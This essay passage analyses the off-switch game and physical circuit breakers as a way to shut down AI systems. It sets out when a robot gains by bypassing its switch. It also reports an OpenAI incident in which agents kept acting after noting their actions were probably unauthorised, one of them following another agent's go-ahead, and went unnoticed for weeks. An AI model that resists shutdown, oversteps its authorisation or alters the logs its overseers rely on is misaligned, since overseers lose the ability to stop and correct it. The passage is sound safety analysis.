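Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average. If the person always judges the plan correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points on average. The robot gains 4 points over acting immediately by leaving the switch alone, because the person will stop the plan whenever it is bad.

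Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The result changes when people make mistakes. The table uses the same stakes and shows the average value of each choice to the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait, if the person is always right | Wait, if the person is right 90% of the time |
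|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

In the bottom row, the robot does better by bypassing a person who is wrong one time in ten. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that favours its plan gains by waiting only if it thinks the person is more likely than it is to be right. A robot that is completely certain of its plan will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

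Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve. The robot's gain from waiting is then:

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the plan, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its true value. C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure and the person's decisions are informative, and less if it expects a lot from the plan and the person often overrules it.

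Sometimes a robot should ignore its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful plans. This problem gets worse as the number of possible plans grows.

The model depends on strong assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge one important limitation, which is that the robot can learn about its plan only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Many AI agents do have other sources, because they can search the internet or run experiments.

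*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the model's bell-curve beliefs and particular pattern of human error as often unnatural, and extends the model to other beliefs and error patterns. The robot's choice still depends on how much it trusts its own judgement compared with the person's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with an imperfect person, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. It also notes that the model requires the robot and person to start from the same known set of beliefs, which is unlikely in practice. This is a serious weakness, because a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's values or competence may resist correction even though its designers followed the theory. In its 2026 summary of the debate, *The Veto Variable* attributes that objection to a researcher named Carey.

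The most basic assumption of the off-switch game is that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. For a machine that cares only about finishing its task, the person's decision to stop it carries no useful information and is just an obstacle. The agents in the OpenAI incident were pursuing test answers, and some continued even after noting that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. One agent paused because of its doubts, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. The off-switch game doesn't cover this situation, because its robot never has to work out who is entitled to give permission.

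Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on uncertainty. According to *The Veto Variable*, Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, which would have little reason either to prevent its shutdown or to cause it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires an agent to do neither, and to work effectively until it is shut down.

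A physical switch could help even if the theory only partly works. In the game, the robot loses no points for bypassing the switch. The robot in the bottom row of the table gains only half a point by bypassing it, so waiting would be the better choice if defeating a barrier lost it more than half a point. But the barrier would have to be much stronger for a machine with a lot to gain from continuing, and nobody can yet read a model's goals well enough to calculate how strong.

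### What software cannot reach

The best argument for a physical switch is that software can't close a breaker that has to be closed by hand. While the breaker is open, no command, forged licence or weakness in cryptography will make current flow across the gap. This will stay true as models improve, whereas a circuit that checks signatures may become less secure.

The argument applies only to a breaker that is independent. Many breakers have motors or coils that let staff operate them remotely, and anyone who controls the network might be able to close one again. The breaker also has to interrupt both the battery supply and the grid. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, argues for simple mechanical breakers with no internet connection, which would trip automatically in an emergency. The proposal is a personal blog post in which Rosenfeld asks others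 to develop the idea. Automatic tripping looks difficult because a breaker with no data connection can sense current or heat, but neither shows whether a computation is dangerous.

The best reply is that people and computers decide when the breaker opens. Nitzberg told Hall that "there are people involved", and that they may have to decide before they have all the information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to know before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident is coming from, which action would do the least damage, and who can carry it out. Most of this information would reach officials through logs, screens and messages, some of which the AI might be able to alter. Detection is also the first step in the Brown University ladder, and the later steps depend on it.

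Suppose, with invented figures, that people recognised the danger in time in 70% of emergencies and the breaker worked 99% of the time. Together they would stop about 69% of emergencies. Raising the breaker's reliability to 99.99% would add less than one percentage point, while raising recognition to 80% would add about ten. OpenAI's 54-day delay suggests that recognition is now the weaker of the two.

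That is a reason to spend more on monitoring and to give staff some information from instruments outside the AI's reach, such as a separate meter on the building's outgoing data. The breaker is still worth having, because if staff recognised the danger but the AI controlled every software shutdown command, a hand-operated breaker might be their only remaining way to stop it.

People also decide when to turn the machines back on. On 5 July 2026, two weeks before the alert that exposed the agents, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage the agents had caused. The team rebuilt the affected service, and the company restarted its tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. If someone had cut the power on 5 July, the same people would probably have restored it just as soon, because they believed they had fixed the problem.
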